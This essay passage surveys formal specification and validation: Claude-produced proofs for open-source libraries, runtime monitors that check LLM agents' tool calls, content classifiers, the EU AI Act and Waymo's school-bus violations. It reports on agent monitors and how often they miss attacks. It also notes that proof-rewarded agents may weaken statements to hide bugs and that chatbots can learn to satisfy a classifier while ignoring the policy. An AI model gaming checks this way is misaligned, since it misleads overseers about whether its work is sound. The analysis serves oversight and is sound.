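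Kleppmann expects cheap proofs to make people verify far more software, including AI-written code. Each proof needs a specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, showed how far the cost of proofs had fallen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

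The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The older seL4 proof took years of expert effort for about 8,700 lines of code, but it proved much more, since it showed that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

Claude was given a definition of "secure". The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes, so each already had small test programs. A test passes if the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Anthropic expressed this requirement as a property of the compiled program. Claude then proved that 239 of the test programs meet it for every input under 64 megabytes, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

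The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux, a fixed amount of memory, and a single thread. They don't rule out other bugs, so a decompression program that returns the wrong file without crashing could still satisfy the requirement.

These proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Rocq checks the proofs, but people still have to check the requirement and the test programs, which can be faulty. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 OSS-Fuzz tests across 70 projects and submitted 53 fixes, 45 of which it lists as verified or merged. If a faulty test never calls the function it was written for, proving that the test can't crash doesn't show whether that function can crash.

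The project worked at this scale because one kind of requirement suited all the programs. "Don't crash" means the same thing for an image library as for a compression library. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the general approach, in which people define once how to generate specifications for a class of tasks and machines then complete any number of those tasks. Traffic law offers little opportunity for this because each of Virginia's 108 sections requires something different.

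### Can models find the gaps as well?

If models can write specifications, they may also be able to find what is missing from them. Formalising a design exposes gaps, whether people or models do it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes engineers who began proving properties of a blockchain payment rule from its design document and found a mistake within weeks, before anyone had written the software. Tolmach and Klaus mention a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise an existing program and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find software behaviour that breaks unwritten rules, and the simplest ones worked best.

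But models also produce convincing specifications of the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a team that asked Claude to specify how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

In another example, the researchers gave a model a deliberately false algebra step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model's formal version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true, and a proof checker would accept a proof that the false conclusion follows from it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way instead of reporting a bug.

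Having another model review the specification catches only some of these errors. In one cited study, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Agreement between models isn't enough either. In the Virginia study, the drafts converged for 107 of the 108 laws, yet 17 of the resulting formulas failed even the weak test.

Human review also has limits. Saha and colleagues first tried comparing the Virginia formulas with the text of the laws and found it so difficult and slow that they switched to judging sequences of events.

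The successes are mostly in software, where a suspected bug is fairly easy to confirm by running the program and watching it fail. A suspected gap in a traffic formula can't be confirmed this way, because someone has to decide what the law requires. Models therefore seem more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them. The sequences on which Saha and colleagues' drafts disagree would serve well as such cases if the system sent them to a lawyer instead of another model. A lawyer who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a car may move off when the bus's lights have stopped flashing but a child is still crossing.

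## Can the rules for AI agents and chatbots be checked by machine?

Language models also have rules to follow. A chatbot without tools only produces text. A model becomes an agent when a company lets it use software tools, so that it can send a payment or delete a file, and some of its actions are hard to undo.

A tool call is a structured record of the tool's name, the values the agent passed to it and the result, so a program can build predicates from it much as it can from a car's speed and position. There is no similar record for a rule such as "give no dangerous advice" to refer to.

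Most safety tests for agents don't use rules a machine can check, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 61% had no stated requirements. Another 24% had only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key word. Hong and colleagues also examined three benchmarks with concrete rules. Ordinary program code could enforce 74% of those requirements, and 95% of the enforceable ones needed only simple checks. The enforceable share would probably be much lower for agents in general, since so few benchmarks have concrete rules.

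### A rule about flights already flown

One of the concrete rules forbids an airline's customer-service agent from canceling a reservation once the passenger has flown any part of it. The easiest way to apply this rule is to put it in the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request, because nothing forces the model to comply. On the benchmark that contains the airline rule, Hong and colleagues report that GPT-4o broke requirements in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%.

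Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, put the check outside the model. Their program intercepts each action before it happens and compares it with rules that have three parts. One of their examples concerns payments:

- trigger: the agent is about to transfer money
- check: the recipient is not a family member
- enforce: ask the user to confirm

A rule can also stop the agent, make it reconsider or run a different action instead. The checks take a few milliseconds, but they work only if the predicate tests the right thing. In the example, a user wants to pay a son called Bob. A predicate that compares first names would also accept a new colleague called Bob, so the predicate needs to check something like an account number.

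A later system, Soteria, handles rules that link several calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, express the airline rule like this:

for every cancel(*r*), there is an earlier none-flown(*r*) that returned "true"

Here *r* is the reservation number, which has to be the same in both calls.

| Calls the agent makes | Verdict on the cancellation |
|---|---|
| none-flown(123) returns "true", then cancel(123) | allowed |
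| cancel(123) | blocked, no check |
| none-flown(456) returns "true", then cancel(123) | blocked, wrong reservation |
| none-flown(123) returns "false", then cancel(123) | blocked, wrong answer |

The formula doesn't limit how old the check may be. If an agent checks at nine and cancels at eleven, the cancellation passes even if the flight left at ten. This hardly matters in a five-minute chat, but the formula would need a time limit on the check for an agent that works on a case for days. The formula also relies on the airline's database being right about who has flown.

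### Checking the plan before the action

Blocking a bad call can leave an agent's task half finished. For example, the agent may have already booked a replacement flight when it is blocked from cancelling the old one. A monitor that only blocks calls also can't make the agent carry out a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, which one of Soteria's rules requires.

Soteria therefore has the model first write a plan, as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them, and an automatic verifier checks every path through it. In one example, the model plans to look up a booking, work out how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was within 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because it doesn't include a check for whether a flight has already been flown, and the model has to fix it. A monitor still checks each call during the task, since the agent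 may not follow its plan.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, no run under Soteria broke a formula. When He and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the same tasks, between 46.5% and 93.0% of its runs were free of violations, depending on the model and the benchmark. Soteria's perfect score is expected, because its monitor blocks any call that breaks the formulas used for scoring. The score doesn't measure whether those formulas match the airline's policy, and He and colleagues corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results.

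The effect on usefulness is more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. On a set of file and document tasks, it completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without any checks, it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. On these tasks, Soteria therefore reduced the number completed but increased the number completed without a violation.

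Some rules depend on where information came from. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) record which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. They can then block an email to an outsider that depends on both a confidential file and a document from an untrusted source, while allowing one that depends only on a public document.

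### Rules taken from a company handbook

He and colleagues needed a few hours to formalise the policy for each benchmark. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) leaves more of this work to a language model. GPT-4o extracts each policy from a document, translates it into temporal logic, splits up vague rules and merges duplicates. Human experts may then review the result.

When an agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action, and smaller models and searches determine which predicates are true. Each rule has a weight learned from examples, so one badly translated rule doesn't block every action. The system allows an action if the weighted rules favour acting over not acting, within a margin the user can set. Weighting the rules reduces false alarms but loses the certainty of strict rules.

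One of its rules comes from the handbook of the software company GitLab:

( confidential-data and not user-authorized ) implies not delete-data

The handbook forbids users to delete confidential information without authorisation, which presumably means the company's permission. But elsewhere Chen and colleagues explain a nearly identical rule as requiring the user's consent. An employee who tells an agent to delete a customer database has consented, but may have no right to delete it. This is another example of the congruence problem, in a formula with three predicates.

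### False alarms and misses

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recordings that other researchers had published, including thousands of attempts to trick agents into harmful actions. Their five general rules require approval before any risky step, such as deleting data or paying someone.

| Checker | Tested on | False alarms | Misses |
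|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, rules written by people | risky programming requests | 58 of the 333 programs it stopped | up to 31 programs |
| ShieldAgent | web tasks, half of them unsafe | 4.8% of safe runs | 9.9% of broken rules |
| Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules | recorded attacks on agents | 29.3% of harmless runs | 29.9% of successful attacks |
| Kekatos and colleagues, unknown-payee rule | recorded attacks, banking only | 24.0% of harmless runs | 30.0% of successful attacks |

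The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when violations are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe. With a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, ShieldAgent would flag about 48 of the 990 safe runs. Even if it also caught all 10 unsafe runs, more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

The five general rules did badly because the recordings of attacks contained no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before every payment flags them all. In banking tasks, where the job is to pay people, the rules flagged nearly four-fifths of the harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records, had a false alarm rate of 24%, compared with 44% for the general payment rule. It also caught fewer attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. The false alarm figures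 are rough because the comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs.

With rules written by people, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action by a simulated household robot, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of stopped actions that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous actions that were stopped. However, the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, so it is unclear whether the rules more often stopped safe actions or missed dangerous ones. One rule, meant to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another did not treat putting a kettle full of wine on the stove as dangerous.

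An agent may also keep breaking rules after a checker detects its violations. When ShieldAgent gave a web agent feedback at each step, the share of its successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that tries to intervene earlier by estimating how likely the agent's current situation is to lead to a violation.

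### Rules about what a chatbot says

The checks above work best when everything relevant is a tool call, but users often give permission in conversation instead. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations and found that in 52.5% of them, the customer explicitly agreed before the agent changed anything. Those customers agreed in ordinary sentences, and none of the agent's tools recorded an approval. A program that checks for permission therefore needs some way to interpret replies such as "yes, go ahead, but keep the return flight".

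*Sapien* (2026) describes one solution, in which a rule can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. If a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice, ordinary code checks that the agent sends only one email, to Alice. The model checks only whether the text is a faithful summary. Its answer can make the rule stricter but never looser, so a wrong answer can't let the email go to anyone else.

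A chatbot rule may depend entirely on whether content is illegal. GitLab's handbook, for example, bans illegal content, and ShieldAgent writes this rule as "illegal-content implies not create-content". A program can evaluate this formula instantly once the content is labeled legal or illegal. To get that label, ShieldAgent can send the text to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.

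Developers usually build a content classifier in four steps:

1. Staff write a policy that describes the forbidden categories, with examples and exceptions.
2. People label a large number of messages according to the policy.
3. A model learns to predict the labels and gives each new message a score, say from 0 to 1.
4. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks anything above it.

Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known classifier of this general kind. For its "constitutional classifiers", Anthropic used a language model to generate much of the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

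Suppose a policy bans "meaningful help with poisoning someone", and a nursing student asks which common medicines are dangerous together. The classifier that enforces the policy gives the answer a score of 0.62. The system blocks the answer if the threshold is 0.6 and allows it if the threshold is 0.65, and nobody consults the policy in either case. If the company later uses the same classifier to count violations, the count also reflects what the classifier flags rather than what the policy bans. The classifier has become the working definition of a violation, so rewriting the policy changes nothing until someone relabels the training examples and retrains it.

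Some newer classifiers read the policy with each message, so edits to it take effect immediately. The working definition is then the model's interpretation of the policy. A chatbot trained against a classifier of any kind can learn to satisfy the classifier without following the policy, like the AI models that passed tests without doing the task.

Classifiers are still necessary because explicit conditions on actions are a poor substitute for them. Kekatos and colleagues tested their general rules on 571 records. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, misinformation, bad advice or similar problems. The rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

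### Readers who disagree about the same rule

People who label messages under the same policy often disagree, and the usual way of reporting agreement can hide this. Suppose two people label the same 100 messages and each marks 10 as harmful, with only 5 marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 messages, yet they agree on just a third of the 15 that at least one of them marked as harmful.

Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

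kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark a tenth of the messages at random would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. Agreement can be much higher on factual questions. When a researcher on Hong and colleagues' team and a small language model each judged whether 100 papers proposed a benchmark, kappa was 0.88.

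In the AgentSpec study, Wang and colleagues disagreed with the dataset's creators about what was dangerous. The creators had chosen requests they considered risky, and AgentSpec's rules stopped 333 of the resulting programs. Wang and colleagues inspected those programs and judged 58 harmless, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization", which concerns how a program loads stored data. They judged each program by what it would do, even if it used a technique that the dataset labelled risky.

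A single model can also reach different verdicts depending on how it receives the rules. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o check the same recorded runs against the same policies in two ways. In one set of tests, when it received the whole policy at once, it identified 31.5% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the safe runs. When it considered one rule at a time, it identified 69.0% and wrongly flagged 18.1%.

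*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this problem with one that courts face. Legal systems limit disagreement partly by rewriting unclear rules and partly through canons, which are shared conventions for interpreting a text. For example, one canon holds that a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed. The paper similarly proposes revising the rules that a panel of AI models disagrees on and telling the models how to interpret them. Both methods made the panel's judgements more consistent. Consistency is useful because a developer can't enforce a rule that means something different each time. But consistent judgements can still be wrong, and courts have an appeal procedure to correct wrong ones.

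### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses similar language. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to reduce the dangers until the remaining risk is "acceptable". It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure for either. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but it can become part of a high-risk system if a company uses it to choose whom to interview.

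Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these technical standards for the Act's requirements. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. An assessor can then compare the provider's tests and documents with the standard instead of debating what "acceptable" means.

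This will probably make the provider's procedure easier to check than the risk itself. The same requirement covers exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and no single error rate would suit them all, so a standard can more easily require a provider to set its own limits before testing, justify them and keep records. A machine could confirm that the limits exist and that the system met them, but a person would have to judge whether they were strict enough. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models similarly has each developer define its own levels of risk and explain which it accepts.

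The standards bodies are late, having missed the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's original request. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was still pressing the Commission for more openness in the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in eight listed areas and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents the changes as helping companies while leaving the main provisions in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that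 they are largely cosmetic and mainly provide more time. The extra time matters because, without standards, each provider would have to work out for itself what "acceptable" requires, but the delay doesn't make the word any clearer.

### From the Act to a set of benchmarks

Researchers had already tried to make the Act testable without waiting for the standards. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's requirements into technical ones for language models and attaches existing benchmarks to them. For example, it derives a robustness requirement from the principle of technical robustness and attaches a benchmark called BoolQ Contrast Set. The benchmark uses yes-or-no questions about short passages, with small edits that change the right answer, to test whether the model changes its answer correctly.

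The researchers ran the benchmarks on 12 leading models of the time, which are now several generations old. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), which summarises the project, counts about 27 benchmarks and reports that none of the models fully complied. "Complied" overstates what a benchmark result can show, because the Act sets no pass mark for reading comprehension.

COMPL-AI found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks as well as in the models. It also notes that providers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators private information, which no outside test of a model can replace. Some requirements had no suitable benchmark, and the published table lists no technical requirement for human agency. Whether people can overrule a system depends on how much time and authority their employer gives them, which testing the model alone can't measure.

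## How can anyone tell that a written requirement is the right one?

A proof compares two written things, such as a program and a formula. Nobody has written down what Texas legislators meant by their school-bus law in a form a proof could use, so no proof can show that a formula matches their intent. Engineers have to look for other evidence, which they call validation. Validation can begin before any software exists and continues after the cars are on the road.

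### Two translations of one rule

A project can start by having two teams formalise the same rule independently. A program then searches for a short sequence of events that one formula allows and the other forbids, as Saha and colleagues' system did with drafts from language models. A lawyer decides which formula classifies that sequence correctly.

The school-bus rule already has two official versions. One is the Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*. The other is in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), where NHTSA had to define the behaviour it was investigating at Waymo. It covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is loading or unloading them, or is finishing, and passing a bus at any time while its stop arm is out.

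If a bus driver waves a car on while the stop arm is out, a car that proceeds obeys the Texas section but exhibits the behaviour NHTSA asked about. The two definitions probably also give different results when the lights have gone off but a child is still crossing. NHTSA's wider definition makes sense because it wanted to hear about every relevant incident. But a carmaker that designed its cars to one definition and counted violations by the other would get confusing totals.

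When two teams separately write the same requirement, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is right than it may seem, because both can make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a million tests on 27 programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, presumably because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Similarly, two teams turning traffic law into requirements could easily both assume that a left-turn lane separates two roadways, which is wrong under Texas law.

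### Cases decided in advance

Lawyers can catch that sort of mistake by deciding a set of cases before they see any formula. The table compares some cases with the first formula for the school-bus rule. That formula requires a car within five metres of a flashing bus to be stationary until the lights stop.

| Case | Under the Texas section | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| the car stops 6 m from the bus and waits for the lights to go off | lawful | pass |
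| the bus driver waves the car on while the lights flash | lawful | violation |
| a car coming the other way, two lanes across from the bus, drives past | unlawful | pass |
| the lights come on when the car is 3 m away at 40 km/h | a lawyer has to decide | violation |

The third case is a real incident involving a Waymo car. Two ordinary traffic lanes are together at least six metres wide, so the car never came within five metres of the bus. That threshold exempts much of the oncoming traffic on a wide road, although it looked like a harmless reading of "immediately before" in California's statute.

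A useful set of test cases has one on each side of every boundary in the law, including each exception. Two lawyers should decide the cases separately. If they disagree, the law itself may be unsettled, and in that case no formula can be right yet. The lawyers should withhold some cases from the people writing the formula, who might otherwise adjust it until it passes the cases they know about. Even then, the set covers only situations that somebody thought of.

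### Contradictions and empty rules

Some faults can be found without a lawyer, because the rules are inconsistent with one another. Researchers at the University of York have studied this for care robots. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to turn broad principles such as autonomy and privacy into rules a robot could follow, called SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural).

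Their best-known conflict concerns a robot that helps someone dress. A robot that respects its user's autonomy should open the curtains when she asks. If she is undressed, opening them exposes her to the street. The resulting rule has two layers of exceptions:

- when the user asks, open the curtains
- unless she is undressed, in which case leave them closed and tell her why
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them

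People found that conflict by discussion. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that finds conflicts automatically. The user writes each rule in a restricted language with the words "when", "then", "unless" and "within". The tool translates the rules into a mathematical model of events and time, and a checker searches for situations in which the robot can't obey two rules at once. It also finds redundant rules, which add nothing to the others.

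Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 60 seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them until dressing is finished. Both sound sensible, but if the user asks at the start of a two-minute dressing session, the robot has to break one of them. The checker can detect this conflict, but a carer or the user has to choose which rule takes priority.

Such faults seem to be common. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine projects in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules. A related tool found 62 problems in them, including conflicts, redundancies and rules so restrictive that the system couldn't do its job.

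A checker can also find empty formulas, which no behaviour could violate. A subtler test is to replace part of a formula and check whether the verdict changes, which can reveal parts that have no effect. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2001), who worked on chip designs at IBM, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* that about a fifth of their formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's surroundings.

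### Recordings and sources

The next step is to run the formulas on recorded behaviour, as the Munich researchers did with motorway traffic. The Austin school district has unusually good recordings for this, because its buses have cameras that film cars passing the stop arm. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a police official as saying that the district has issued more than 7,000 violation notices. A formula is too lenient if it passes many of those drivers, and too strict if it fails drivers who waited properly.

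The cameras' position on the buses matters because a car's own log is a poor test of a rule about flashing lights if the car sometimes fails to detect them.

Finally, each formula needs a record of where it came from. For the part of the school-bus formula that lets a driver proceed on the bus driver's signal, the record might contain:

- the source, section 545.066(a)(2)(B), and the date of the version used
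- the predicate, and what counts as a signal
- who chose that definition and why
- the lawyers' cases that test it

If each formula is linked to the section of law it encodes, engineers can find every formula that depends on that section when a legislature amends it or a court interprets it. NHTSA made a similar request of Waymo in December 2025, requiring it to state whether it believed its approach complied with each applicable school-bus law, on what basis, and whether the approach varied from place to place.

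### The safety case

A safety case gathers this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about the world and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also has to state the assumptions that nobody has proved. A fragment for the school-bus rule might look like this:

- **Claim 1:** the car doesn't endanger children by passing stopped school buses.
  - **Claim 2:** a car that obeys the formula doesn't pass a bus illegally. *Evidence:* the second team's formula, the lawyers' cases and the bus-camera recordings.
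  - **Claim 3:** the driving software obeys the formula whenever its data are right. *Evidence:* a computer-checked proof.
  - **Claim 4:** the data are wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus. *Evidence:* tests with real buses in different light and weather.
  - **Assumption A:** a car that doesn't pass illegally doesn't endanger the children.
  - **Assumption B:** nothing else, on or off the car, can overrule the formula.

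The proof supports only claim 3. If everything else in the fragment holds, the car passes illegally in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. If assumption B is false and remote staff wrongly send the car on in 2 out of 1,000 encounters, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, even though the proof is still valid. Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer ask who else can move the car.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around the safety case. The standard, whose main author was Koopman, gives a long list of topics that the safety case must cover. It requires an independent assessment, and the developer must keep checking the safety case after the vehicles are in service. It doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a pass mark.

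The checks after deployment use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false. For claim 4, a developer could compare the cars' data with recordings from the buses. If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses and the cars' data are wrong 20 times, the error rate is 4 in 1,000 and the claim has failed, even if nobody was hurt. Assumption B also needs an indicator, such as the number of times a remote worker sends a car past a bus. UN Regulation No. 185 also requires monitoring after launch.

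The obvious weakness of a company's safety case is that the people writing it want a particular answer. Leveson (2011) argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The usual example is the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

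Defenders reply that the bias doesn't come from the format. A company filling in a regulator's checklist also wants to pass, and a checklist gives it less chance to discover what the list omits. Defenders have also revised the method. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks authors to record possible reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and to address each one. This is an improvement, though a team can list weak doubts and easily dismiss them. Leveson prefers analysis that starts by asking how the system could cause harm, and the two approaches are compatible. An indicator based on somebody else's cameras is harder to influence than either.

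### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car that came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The bus's lights were flashing, and its stop arm and front crossing arm were out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents were very likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

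The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

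Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times students board and leave buses. In an email, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but kept its cars running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software changes sufficient.

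Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had updated between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

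Five of Austin's 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the school district about its software. They are weak evidence of whether the software fix worked, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may not have had it. Later incidents are stronger evidence. By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

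On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Austin's first 19 incidents all came before that date in November 2025. If NHTSA counted all 19, it must also know of at least 20 later ones, far more than either city has made public.

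The query doesn't establish that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging if it holds for every city where Waymo operates, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer.

### The rule, the data and the driving

The Texas law was not to blame for the fault in the recall. A bus with flashing lights and students getting off is about as clear a case as traffic law offers, and the car had often stopped for it. The trouble came from a second requirement. In the York researchers' style, the two would be:

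- when a school bus is signalling, stay stopped until it isn't
- when the car is impeding a priority vehicle, move

These conflict whenever the car treats the bus it is waiting for as a vehicle it is impeding. If somebody had first written both behaviours down as rules, a consistency check could have found the conflict before any change to the prediction software. Tests on the earlier releases might well have missed it, because the features were already present but didn't produce this behaviour until August. Writing such rules may be difficult, however, because much of a modern driving system is learned, and Waymo hasn't published how these features work.

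NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a case in which the data were wrong. On 12 January 2026, a car on a five-lane street in Austin stopped for an oncoming bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A monitor that accepted this answer would have recorded no violation. A better arrangement would let a remote worker's answer keep a car stopped but not release it while the car's own sensor data still suggest a signalling bus. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily, as a train does when a broken wire makes a track circuit show an empty track as occupied.

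Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers were hardly a good example either.

Many of the remaining incidents are hard to classify. Koopman says that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed. The recall describes cars moving off again after stopping, so it doesn't explain these cases. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to that fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations probably had another cause. The software may have missed the lights, or it may have registered them and failed to act. Video from a bus can't show which happened, though the car's records might. NHTSA has asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each potential violation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November, partly because they had also failed to stay stopped for police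 hand signals.

### What an injury count would have missed

Waymo's main defence has been its overall record. Koopman quotes a statement that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human benchmarks, and replies that a good driver who passes a stopped school bus still gets a ticket. He also compares the 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin, a rate of 12%, with about 1% for the city's human drivers. That comparison is rough because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. A fair comparison needs the number of times each vehicle encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide.

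The injury record can't settle the matter, because illegal passes seldom end in a crash. According to Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters School Bus Safety Efforts* (2016), failing to stop for a school bus contributed to 45 crashes in the whole of Texas in 2015, while Austin's district alone has since issued thousands of notices. Suppose each illegal pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. The chance of at least one collision in 24 passes is then

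1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4%

A safety performance indicator based on injuries would therefore almost certainly have stayed at zero through all 24 violations. An indicator that counted cars moving while the lights flashed could have crossed its threshold in September 2025, when Waymo's monitoring detected what the company later called the first known case.
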